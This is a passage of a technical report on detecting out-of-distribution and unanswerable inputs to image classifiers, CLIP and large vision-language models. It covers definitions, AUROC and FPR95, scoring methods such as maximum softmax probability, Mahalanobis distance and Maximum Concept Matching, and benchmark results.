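# Detecting out-of-distribution and unanswerable inputs to large vision-language models without a reference distribution

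## What counts as an unexpected or unanswerable input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside the data or classes a machine-learning system is meant to handle. Inputs that fall inside are in-distribution (ID). Researchers developed the task mainly for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A classifier whose only classes are cat and dog will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and flags the aeroplane so that a person can check it or the system can stop.

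Large vision-language models (LVLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, take images and text and generate text. A user can show such a model any picture and ask any question about it, a task known as visual question answering (VQA). This allows failures that don't arise with a classifier that only tells cats from dogs. The question may be about an object that isn't in the picture, or the user may offer a list of answers that lacks the right one. Researchers have redefined "out-of-distribution" more than once to cover these models, and the older definitions are still in use.

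### How an LVLM produces an answer

A typical LVLM joins an image encoder to a language model. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, lists these parts for the open models it tests. LLaVA-NeXT-8B, for instance, combines the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an image encoder from CLIP, an earlier model that matches pictures with captions.

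The encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for text, and the model receives them together with the question's tokens (words or pieces of words). The model passes the sequence through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds one vector per token, called the hidden state. From the last layer it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

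No step in next-token generation checks whether the question suits the picture. The token probabilities add up to one for any input, so the model can always produce a next token. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the question has no answer. The model generates an abstention the same way it generates an answer such as "red" or "blue", so it abstains only if training has made those tokens likely in that situation.

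### Changes in appearance and changes in content

An input can differ from the training data in two ways. In a covariate shift, the appearance changes but the correct label stays the same, as when a photograph of a cat is blurred. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of image corruption, typed instead of handwritten characters, and cartoons instead of photographs. In a semantic shift, the content changes and none of the classifier's labels is correct, as when a cat-and-dog classifier receives an image of an aeroplane.

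Lin and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images x but not in the relation between images and labels y, that is, P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x) while P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x). Semantic shift means that the training and test labels do not overlap. Researchers further divide semantic shift into near-OOD, where the images resemble the known classes in content, and far-OOD, where they do not. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a fox is near-OOD and an aeroplane is far-OOD.

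A good system should keep answering under a modest covariate shift, because rejecting every grainy photograph would make it useless. Under a semantic shift, a classifier should reject the input, because the correct label is not on its fixed list of outputs and any answer would be wrong. An LVLM has such a list only when the user imposes one. Otherwise, it can name the new object, for example by writing "aeroplane", instead of rejecting the input.

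### How the definition moved away from training data

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, July 2024) surveys how the definition changed as the models did. The June 2025 revision adds an experimental comparison of eight detectors and gives the same account of the definition.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is conventionally one that comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. In practice, this usually meant an input whose class was absent from the training labels. This definition worked because researchers had the training set and could list its classes. The related fields of anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition and outlier detection addressed similar problems with slightly different assumptions, for example about whether the system must also classify the normal inputs.

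The conventional account no longer works for CLIP, which appeared in 2021, because CLIP's pretraining covers so much that absence from the training data no longer identifies the images a user wants to reject. Suppose someone uses CLIP to sort pictures of cats and dogs. CLIP's training data almost certainly include aeroplanes, but this user needs the system to reject a picture of one. Miyai and colleagues therefore report a new definition, under which an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named, regardless of what the model saw in pretraining. *Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2024) applies the same idea to LVLMs by listing the class names in the prompt.

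After general-purpose LVLMs appeared, Miyai and colleagues described a task they call Unsolvable Problem Detection, which tests whether a model withholds an answer when the right option is missing, when all the options are irrelevant, or when the question does not fit the image. Their survey says OOD detection "has evolved into" this task. They have a stake in that claim, since Miyai also led the work that introduced the task, and the survey describes research on LVLMs as being at an early stage. Not all researchers have adopted this view. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) still defines an OOD input as one from a different distribution than the training data, even though it studies CLIP-like models.

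There are at least three objections to defining unexpected inputs to an LVLM as those outside its training data. First, Lin and colleagues point out that most mainstream models are either closed or release only their parameters, so outsiders cannot inspect the data or verify that a given image lies outside them. Second, web-scale data do not come with a finite list of categories, so even a researcher who collects very rare objects cannot be sure the model has never seen them. Third, what a model has seen is not the same as what a user wants it to handle. This last objection seems the most serious, because disclosing the training data would not resolve it.

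Lin and colleagues nevertheless try to rescue a notion of unfamiliarity. They ask whether training modelled the link between an object and its name well, whether or not the category occurred in the data. On their definition an object counts as OOD if it sits in the background with little connection to the main scene, or if it appears in an unusual form. To find such cases they use match scores from CLIP and from BLIP-2, another image–text model. Their argument is that the ideal score from this kind of training rises with the pointwise mutual information of image x and caption c,

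PMI(x, c) = log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ],

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. A low score then indicates a weak link. The procedure flags an image–category pair if the score falls below a cut-off, set at 0.05, or if some other category outranks the true one. Pairs that both scoring models flag form the hard set.

The test questions are simple, such as whether the image contains a given object, and the categories are common. GPT-4o, by now an old model, answered 91.95% of the ID pairs and 65.13% of the hard OOD pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Models can therefore still do badly on familiar categories, but it is less certain that unfamiliarity is the cause. A small object half out of view is hard for any viewer to recognize, and low scores from CLIP and BLIP-2 may reflect that difficulty as much as a gap in training. For open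 models, Lin and colleagues also estimate the overlap between their data and the training corpora, and they report that it is negligible. For closed models like GPT-4o, their only evidence is the drop in accuracy, which hard images of any origin would produce.

### Unfamiliar, outside the task, or unanswerable

These definitions rest on three questions that people often confuse: whether the input is unfamiliar to the model, whether it falls outside the user's task, and whether anyone could answer it from what the user has supplied. The answers vary independently, as a few invented examples show.

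| Input | Probably familiar to the model? | Inside the user's task? | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A household assistant receives an ordinary kitchen photo and the question "What is in the closed cupboard?" | Yes | Yes | No |
| An animal-counting app receives a thermal image of one dog and the question "How many animals are there?" | Less so | Yes | Yes |
| A pet-sorting app receives a photo of an aeroplane and the question "What is this?" | Yes | No | Yes |
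| A pet-sorting app receives the same photo and the question "Cat or dog?" | Yes | No | No |

Whether an input is answerable depends on the image, question and options together, so it can't be determined from the image alone. A detector of strange-looking images would accept the kitchen photo, where the model would invent the contents of a cupboard, and might well reject the thermal image, where the answer is clearly "one".

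Two of the questions coincide in the aeroplane rows. When the user supplies a closed list of answers, an image outside the list has no correct answer, so detecting that the image is outside the list also detects that the question is unanswerable. This is why the class-name definition leads naturally to tests with missing answer options. When the question is open-ended, the two questions differ again, and a list of class names does not help with the cupboard case.

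Li and colleagues make a related complaint about detectors for classifiers. Some detectors measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to assign. Users want to know whether the image comes from a different distribution, and neither quantity measures that. An ambiguous image from the normal data can leave a classifier unsure, while a classifier trained on cats and dogs can confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. The argument concerns classifiers trained only on the normal classes, so not all of it applies to LVLMs, but the general warning that a detector may accurately measure the wrong quantity does.

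A question is unanswerable when the given image, text or options support no correct answer. This is different from a question the model gets wrong. If a person can read a number plate in a photo and the model cannot, the question has an answer and the model has failed. Lin and colleagues note that part of the OOD literature has moved towards "failure detection", which counts any misclassified input as OOD and so ignores this difference. Answerability also depends on how much outside knowledge is allowed, which whoever builds a test must decide. For example, "Which city is this?" can be answered from a photo of the Eiffel Tower even if the word "Paris" doesn't appear in it.

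The three questions also require different reference material. To judge whether an input is familiar, a detector needs the training data or a stand-in for them, such as the CLIP scores in OODBench. To judge whether an input belongs to the task, it needs a description of the task, which may be a set of example images or only a list of names. Answerability is the only property that a detector could, in principle, judge from the input itself.

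### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors reduce each input to a single number, the detection score, and compare it with a threshold. Conventions differ on whether a high or a low score means a normal input. In this report, a higher score means a more normal input, and the system rejects any input that scores below the threshold.

Suppose four normal inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three abnormal ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 accepts three of the normal inputs and one abnormal input, the one at 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.75 rejects every abnormal input but also half of the normal ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off across all thresholds by plotting the share of normal inputs accepted against the share of abnormal inputs accepted.

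AUROC, the area under that curve, summarizes the whole range in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen normal input scores higher than a randomly chosen abnormal one, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of a normal and an abnormal input. The normal inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all three abnormal ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two, so the normal input scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, or about 83%. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

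FPR95 describes one point on the curve: the share of abnormal inputs that are accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the normal ones. Lower is better. With only four normal inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them. A threshold of 0.35 accepts all four, along with one of the three abnormal inputs, the one at 0.7, so FPR95 is one third.

A detector can look usable by its AUROC and still have a very poor FPR95. When Kim and colleagues asked GLM-4v-9B, an open LVLM, for confidence scores on a set of near-OOD images, its AUROC was 79.23%, well above chance, but its FPR95 was 100%. Any threshold low enough to accept 95% of the normal images also accepted every abnormal one.

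Results also depend heavily on which abnormal images a researcher chooses, so an AUROC means little unless the test set is named. In the comparison by Miyai and colleagues, eight detectors built on CLIP reached AUROCs between 90.66% and 94.15% when the normal images came from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and the abnormal ones were far-OOD. On near-OOD images, the same detectors scored between 67.18% and 80.94%.

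Neither measure reflects how rare abnormal inputs are in use. If 10 inputs in 1,000 are abnormal, a detector with an FPR95 of 20% catches 8 of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs. It also rejects about 50 of the 990 normal inputs, so roughly six in seven of its alarms are false. Setting that threshold requires collecting normal inputs and looking at their scores, even if the detector computes each score from a single input without comparing it to anything.

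## Image classifiers that judge new images against their training data

In the classical setting, a classifier learns a fixed set of classes from labelled images, and a detector must reject images of anything else. A typical classifier turns an image into a feature vector, the list of numbers in its second-to-last layer. It then uses that vector to compute one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Some detectors use the logits or probabilities, and others use the feature vector.

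### Confidence in the predicted class

The simplest detector rejects an image when the classifier is unsure how to label it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the probability of the top-ranked class, or maximum softmax probability (MSP). For logits z₁, …, z_K the score is

S(x) = max_c exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

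Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses gives one photograph the logits (5, 1, 0). The exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the top class has a softmax probability of 148.4 / 152.1, or about 0.98. A second photograph gets the logits (2, 1.5, 1), whose exponentials are about 7.4, 4.5 and 2.7, so its top class has a probability of about 0.51. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 accepts the first photograph and rejects the second.

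The score can reveal unknown classes because training pushes the logit of the correct class well above the others, and an image of an unknown class often has too few of the learned features to produce such a gap. The score depends only on the gaps between logits, so (2, −2, −3) and (5, 1, 0) both give 0.98, although each logit in the first set is three lower. Some later detectors use the largest logit itself, which would distinguish the two sets.

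Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested how well its outputs distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes in another collection. The AUROC was 95%. It was 91% for a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 85% when a classifier of handwritten digits had to reject typeset characters.

The probabilities were much less useful when taken at face value. The digit classifier assigned random noise an average confidence of 91%, because the exponential function turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The AUROC on noise was still 90%, since real digits tended to score even higher. A developer therefore has to base the cut-off on the scores that normal images receive, rather than choose a number that sounds strict.

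Hendrycks and Gimpel also used MSP to find the classifier's mistakes on ordinary test images, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10. This is useful if the aim is to avoid any wrong answer, but it also means a low score doesn't distinguish an out-of-distribution image from a difficult in-distribution one.

### Distance from the training images

A classifier can be confident about an image that looks nothing like its training data, as long as the image is far from the boundary between classes. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures how far an image's feature vector lies from those of the training images.

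Their method first averages the feature vectors of each class c to get a class mean μ_c. It then pools the deviations from these means into one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. The score of a new image with feature vector f(x) is

S(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in a direction where normal images rarely vary. Take a single class with mean (0, 0), a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second, and no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. Their scores are −4/4 = −1 and −4/0.25 = −16, so the second point looks far more abnormal.

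The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also work well when its features are not Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports that a network's features failed a statistical test for normality.

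Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption and compared each new image with individual training images. Their detector scales every feature vector to length one, giving z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and sorts the training vectors by their distance from z. If z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest, the score is

S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

With k = 1, a single odd training image could make a strange input look normal. With a larger k, the input must resemble several training images to look normal. Sun and colleagues used k = 1,000 with the full ImageNet training set of about 1.2 million images. Scaling the feature vectors lowered FPR95 by about 61 percentage points in one ImageNet experiment. Normal images tend to have longer feature vectors than abnormal ones, so without scaling, normal images can end up far from one another.

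On ImageNet with a standard classifier, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 54.68% over four sets of abnormal images, compared with 87.43% for Mahalanobis distance and 66.95% for MSP. Results varied widely between sets. The nearest-neighbour detector wrongly accepted 10.90% of close-up texture images but 78.15% of images from a collection of places. Training the classifier with a loss that draws images of the same class together lowered its average FPR95 to 38.47%.

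Sun and colleagues also prove that their rule matches the best possible classifier, given their estimate of the normal data's density. The proof assumes that abnormal inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense region of normal data. This is reasonable when nothing is known about the abnormal inputs, but it fits near-OOD images poorly, because fox images will probably lie close to the dog images in feature space rather than spread evenly through it.

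### Four uses of normal data

All three detectors use a reference set of normal images, but at different stages.

| Score | Training the classifier | Estimating means and covariance | Storing features | Setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Labelled images | Not needed | Not needed | Scores of normal images |
| Mahalanobis distance | Labelled images | Features of the training images, grouped by class | Not needed once the statistics exist | Scores of normal images |
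| Nearest neighbours | Labelled images | Not needed | Features of the training images, or of a sample | Scores of normal images |

MSP scores a new image without comparing it to stored data, but the training images have already determined the classes and the usual size of the gaps between logits. The user should set the threshold using images the network was not trained on, since networks are usually more confident about their training examples. These images should also resemble the ones the system will receive, because a threshold that accepts 95% of the pictures from one camera may accept far fewer from another.

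The nearest-neighbour method does not need to store all the training features. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet features, FPR95 was 54.32%, almost the same as with all of them. The stored vectors still carry information about particular images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), whose benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* covers about 40 detection methods, warn that detectors of this kind are vulnerable to privacy attacks.

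### Results on the OpenOOD benchmark

Researchers had tested their detectors on different images and under different rules, so their published figures were hard to compare. OpenOOD fixes the normal images, the abnormal images and the data that a method may use for tuning. The table gives its AUROC figures, in per cent, for two sets of normal images. The last row is ASH, a 2023 method that prunes many of a network's late-layer activations before computing a score.

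| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

ASH is the best of the four detectors on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it beats MSP by a wide margin on far-OOD images but by only about two points on near-OOD images, so seven years of work on scoring rules had done little to improve near-OOD detection, the harder problem. Zhang and colleagues got a better near-OOD result, 82.16%, by combining ASH with a classifier trained on artificially varied images.

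Mahalanobis distance does worst on ImageNet, where it is only slightly better than chance on near-OOD images. Its original results were much better. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and photographs of house numbers as the abnormal data, Lee and colleagues rejected 96.42% of the abnormal images while accepting 95% of the normal ones. The plain distance score rejected only 54.51%. The increase to 96.42% came from a small adjustment to each input and a weighted combination of scores from several layers, with weights fitted on validation images.

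Zhang and colleagues include this work among earlier studies that chose such settings using normal and abnormal test images. Lee and colleagues report that tuning on normal data alone preserves performance. The dataset also matters. ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten, and Sun and colleagues argue that the Gaussian assumption becomes less plausible with more classes and more complex images.

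OpenOOD keeps the categories used for tuning separate from those used for testing. But it gives methods with adjustable settings a small set of abnormal images to tune on, and for ImageNet these images come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets. Someone who doesn't know what kinds of abnormal images to expect may therefore not match the published results.

Near-OOD scores are lower than far-OOD scores on ImageNet, as expected from how Zhang and colleagues formed the groups. ImageNet's classes are so varied that they found it hard to divide the abnormal images by meaning, so they put the collections that were difficult for detectors in the near-OOD group. The CIFAR-10 groups don't have this problem, because Zhang and colleagues formed them by content.

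A further test adds images of the normal classes in unfamiliar forms, such as blurred photographs and drawings, which the detector should accept. The near-OOD AUROC of MSP on ImageNet then falls from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other detectors also lose more than ten points. These results are poor, and this test is probably the more informative one for a user who wants a blurred dog to count as a dog.

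### Adding examples of abnormal images

If detectors struggle to infer the abnormal from the normal, an obvious remedy is to show the classifier some abnormal images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to label normal images correctly and to spread their probability evenly over the classes when they received an image from a separate collection of outliers. The training minimizes

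E_normal[−log p_y(x)] + λ E_outlier[−(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′)],

where p_c is the probability of class c, y is the correct label, K is the number of classes, and λ sets the weight of the second term. If an outlier produced the logits (5, 1, 0) from the earlier example, the second term would be about 3.02. An even split over the three classes would bring it down to its minimum, log 3, or about 1.10. After training, the detector applies MSP as before.

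For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images with every CIFAR picture removed, and the average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. With a 200-class subset of ImageNet as the normal data and other ImageNet images as outliers, it rose from 64.9% to 92.2%. Some of the learning carried over to quite different images, as when a house-number classifier trained with only natural photographs as outliers learned to reject emojis. Images distorted with artificial noise did not work as outliers, because the network memorized the noise pattern.

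OpenOOD reports more mixed results for outlier exposure. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the method reached 88.30% on near-OOD images, the highest of any method. On far-OOD images it reached 81.41%, below the 82.40% of nearest neighbours, which used no outliers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD success to the similarity between the training outliers and one of the test sets.

Li and colleagues tested a related approach, which adds an extra "none of these" class to the classifier. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice. They also found that outlier exposure itself reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 10% for altered images of the normal classes, such as corrupted ones. Training a network to have low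 confidence on a wide variety of unfamiliar pictures apparently also lowers its confidence on some that it should still recognize.

### Modelling the normal images directly

A detector could also use a generative model, which needs neither classes nor outliers. The model learns a probability density p(x) over images, and the detector rejects any image with a low density. This can fail badly. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that advanced generative models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs sometimes assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

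*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) analyses the same pair of datasets and concludes that likelihood alone cannot identify the training set or images like it. For one simplified family of models, it shows that the problem would persist whatever the parameter values. The tested models seemed to capture low-level pixel statistics more than the content of the pictures. The paper leaves open whether other scores or training procedures could make generative models useful for detection. Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection with outlier exposure, but that method again requires abnormal examples.

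Better models would not necessarily solve the problem, because p(x) is only half of the relevant comparison. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is abnormal depend on

p(x | abnormal) / p(x | normal),

and a model of the normal data gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal inputs drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and abnormal inputs from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the normal data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, and its AUROC works out at about 86%. A very bad model whose centre lies far to the left ranks inputs by how small they are, which gives about 92%. The bad model does better because it happens to treat the side where the abnormal inputs lie as the suspicious one. If the abnormal inputs were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would be about 8%.

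The same conflict appeared in real features. Gradually replacing the measured covariance in a Gaussian model of ImageNet features with a generic one worsened the fit to the normal data but steadily improved detection.

An input can also have high density without being typical. A bell curve in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but almost all samples lie about 32 standard deviations from it. A likelihood detector would give the centre point the best score even though samples almost never fall near it.

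### When detection can be learned at all

The bell curves also show why no algorithm could solve the general problem. A learner trained only on the inputs centred on 0 gets the same data whether the abnormal inputs are centred on 2 or on −2. The best detector differs between the two cases, so the training data can't determine which detector to use.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study the limits of OOD detection using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory. In this theory, a problem is learnable if a learner with enough examples will, with high probability, come close to the lowest achievable error. They identify a necessary condition for OOD detection to be learnable and prove that it fails in several scenarios. They add that some of the assumptions behind these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they give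 theoretical support for several existing detectors.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where the same number of examples is enough for every case under consideration, from non-uniform learnability, where the number can depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard, and the paper supplies algorithms for the learnable cases. However, a non-uniform guarantee is hard for users to act on if they don't know how many examples their case needs.

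A lot depends on whether normal and abnormal inputs overlap. Zhang and colleagues define OOD data as falling almost entirely where normal data have practically no probability, which rules out the overlapping bell curves. Photographs of cats and photographs of dogs meet this definition reasonably well, but the feature vectors that a classifier computes from them may not.

### Whether these detectors ask the right question

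Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost exactly with the cats' features, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from normal images with an AUROC of 53.7%. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features did not capture the difference.

This experiment supports their complaint that such detectors measure the wrong quantity, and they claim that no change to the scoring rule can fix this. To test how much information the features contain, they trained a separate linear classifier on both normal and abnormal features, although a real detector could not be trained this way. Even this classifier made errors on difficult abnormal images. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a linear classifier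 can draw only flat boundaries, while nearest-neighbour methods can draw curved ones. Still, the errors suggest that the features lack much of the needed information.

Even when the features contain the information needed to detect abnormal images, a detector may fail to isolate the directions that carry it. Li and colleagues reduced the features to the directions most useful for a given set of abnormal images, and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so a user who doesn't know what abnormal images to expect can't choose the right directions in advance.

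Confidence scores have a different weakness. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could correctly take more than one label, so a classifier is unsure about them even though they are normal images. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to separate these photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 60%. Images of striped textures caused the opposite failure, because the classifier was as confident about them as about normal images, and detection was no better than chance.

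Li and colleagues also argue that a better measure of uncertainty would not help. Some detectors train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of an abnormal input. With unlimited normal data, they argue, the networks would all agree, yet abnormal images would still exist. In their experiment, which varied only the last layer of a network, detection got worse as the training data grew. The argument is less convincing for whole networks. Unlimited pictures of cats and trucks do not necessarily determine how a large network responds to a picture of a dog, so some useful disagreement could remain.

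The benchmark results, including an AUROC of 95.74% on far-OOD images, partly answer the wider objection. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well and that extensive pretraining generally helps. An indirect measure can be good enough when the abnormal images are very different from the normal ones. The objection is strongest for near-OOD images, where the results are weak and improve slowly with scale. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested, Meta's DINOv2, was trained on internet-scale data, but using its features to separate ImageNet from similar images of other classes still gave more than 5% error.

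### What breaks when the model is an LVLM

Most of what these detectors rely on is unavailable for LVLMs. Without the training data, an outsider can't compute class means or store training vectors, and with closed models, they can't get even the features of a new image. Having the data would not help a nearest-neighbour detector much, because almost any photograph would have close neighbours in a web-scale collection.

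LVLMs also produce free text rather than choosing from a fixed set of classes, so there are no class means for Mahalanobis distance and no short list of competing labels for MSP. A model can describe the same animal as "a dog", "a puppy" or "a small brown terrier", and its probability is divided among these wordings. A low top probability may therefore mean only that there are several good ways to begin the sentence, which is one reason measuring uncertainty in generated text requires different methods.

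A user could still build a reference set, for example by collecting a few thousand ordinary requests to a household assistant and storing the model's hidden states for them. This would restore three of the four uses of normal data, though it can't change how the model was trained. The detector would then measure whether a new request resembles the collection, which may be enough if the user wants to keep the assistant to household matters. But resemblance is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer, since an ordinary request, like the one about the closed cupboard, can be unanswerable.

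## CLIP and the use of class names instead of training images

Classical detectors learn what is normal from labelled images. With CLIP, a user can describe what is normal by typing the class names. Researchers call this zero-shot OOD detection because the detector works without training images from the user's task.

### How CLIP compares images with text

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Both encoders produce vectors of the same length, 512 numbers in the version that most of the studies below use. A program can therefore compare an image directly with a sentence. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length one:

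s(x, t) = I(x)·T(t) / (‖I(x)‖ ‖T(t)‖),

where I(x) is the vector of image x and T(t) is the vector of text t.

Training takes a batch of image–caption pairs and, for each image xᵢ with caption tᵢ, minimizes

−log [ exp(s(xᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(xᵢ, t_j)/τ) ].

A second term does the same for each caption across the images. Together, the two terms pull each image towards its own caption and push it away from the other captions in the batch. The temperature τ sets how strongly the softmax responds to differences in similarity.

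To use CLIP as a classifier, the user writes one sentence per class, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. One sentence will always be the most similar, so this method shares an ordinary classifier's flaw of assigning a class even to an image that belongs to none of the classes.

### Maximum Concept Matching

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned these similarities into a detection score called Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). If sᵢ is the similarity between the image and the sentence for class i, and there are K classes, the score is

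S_MCM(x) = max_i exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ).

This score has the same form as maximum softmax probability (MSP), but it uses similarities to class names instead of a trained classifier's logits. The sentence vectors play the same role as the averages of training images in Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose the classes are dog, cat and horse. A photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 to the three sentences, and a photograph of an aeroplane has similarities of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.20.

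| Image | Similarities | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.354 | 0.9996 |
| Aeroplane | 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.336 | 0.576 |

At a temperature of 1, both scores are close to one third, the value for three equal similarities. Dividing the similarities by 0.01 multiplies the gaps between them by 100 before the exponential, so the dog's score rises almost to 1. The two images' scores are further apart at the lower temperature, but a threshold of 0.345 separates them at τ = 1 as well as 0.8 does at τ = 0.01. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how the scores rank the images.

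Temperature can change how the score ranks images. When τ is large compared with the gaps between similarities, the score is approximately (1/K)[1 + (s_max − s̄)/τ], where s̄ is the average similarity, so it ranks images by how far the best match exceeds the average. When τ is small, the score depends mostly on the best match's lead over the second-best. For example, a photograph of a dog and a cat together might have similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.20, and an unclear image 0.25, 0.22 and 0.22. At τ = 1 the photograph scores slightly higher, 0.345 against 0.340. At τ = 0.01 it scores lower, 0.731 against 0.909, so it looks more abnormal than the unclear image even though it shows two known animals.

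Ming and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for their main results. They observed that an unknown image tends to be about equally similar to all the class names, while a known image is clearly more similar to one of them. With ImageNet as the normal data, the softmax score had an FPR95 of 42.74%, compared with 69.08% for the highest raw similarity. For simpler tasks, such as recognizing pet breeds, the two scores did about equally well.

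They also prove that, if an unknown image's similarities are close enough to equal, the softmax lowers the error rate at any temperature above a certain bound. For one experiment with K = 100 classes they estimate the bound at 0.65, well below the temperature they used. But the bound is sensitive to the detection threshold λ, because the calculation divides by Kλ − 1. They estimate λ at about 0.011, and a threshold of 0.0105 would raise the bound to about 1.25. In that experiment the softmax lowered FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points, which is better evidence for it than the theorem.

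### The 2022 results on ImageNet

MCM is now mainly of historical interest as a detector, but later methods build on it and still use it as a baseline. With ImageNet as the normal data and four sets of abnormal images, its AUROC averaged 90.77%. Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same CLIP image encoder, averaged 73.14%, even though it used the training images and MCM used only the 1,000 class names.

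Mahalanobis distance was a weak baseline for a task with so many classes, and other detectors that used training images did better. Ming and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors and scored its logits with the energy method, which takes the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. With more than a million labelled images, this approach reached 92.26%, only slightly above MCM, which used class names instead.

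Mahalanobis distance did better than MCM in a test with few classes, with an AUROC of 99.55% compared to 98.36%. The normal images were birds photographed against backgrounds such as water, and the abnormal ones had the same backgrounds but showed something else, such as a boat.

MCM's errors also grew with the number of classes. Its FPR95 was 0.33% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, 32.58% on a 100-class subset and 42.74% on all 1,000 classes. With more names on the list, an unknown image is more likely to resemble one of them.

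A user can switch from sorting pets to sorting cars by changing only the list of class names, whereas a classical detector needs new images and usually a newly trained classifier.

### Names of things outside the task

MCM compares an image of an aeroplane only with the names "dog", "cat" and "horse", so the only evidence that the image is out of distribution is three weak matches. A strong match with the word "aeroplane" would be much clearer evidence. Ming and colleagues thought it was usually infeasible to get the names of abnormal classes in advance, but later researchers found that the names do not need to be correct.

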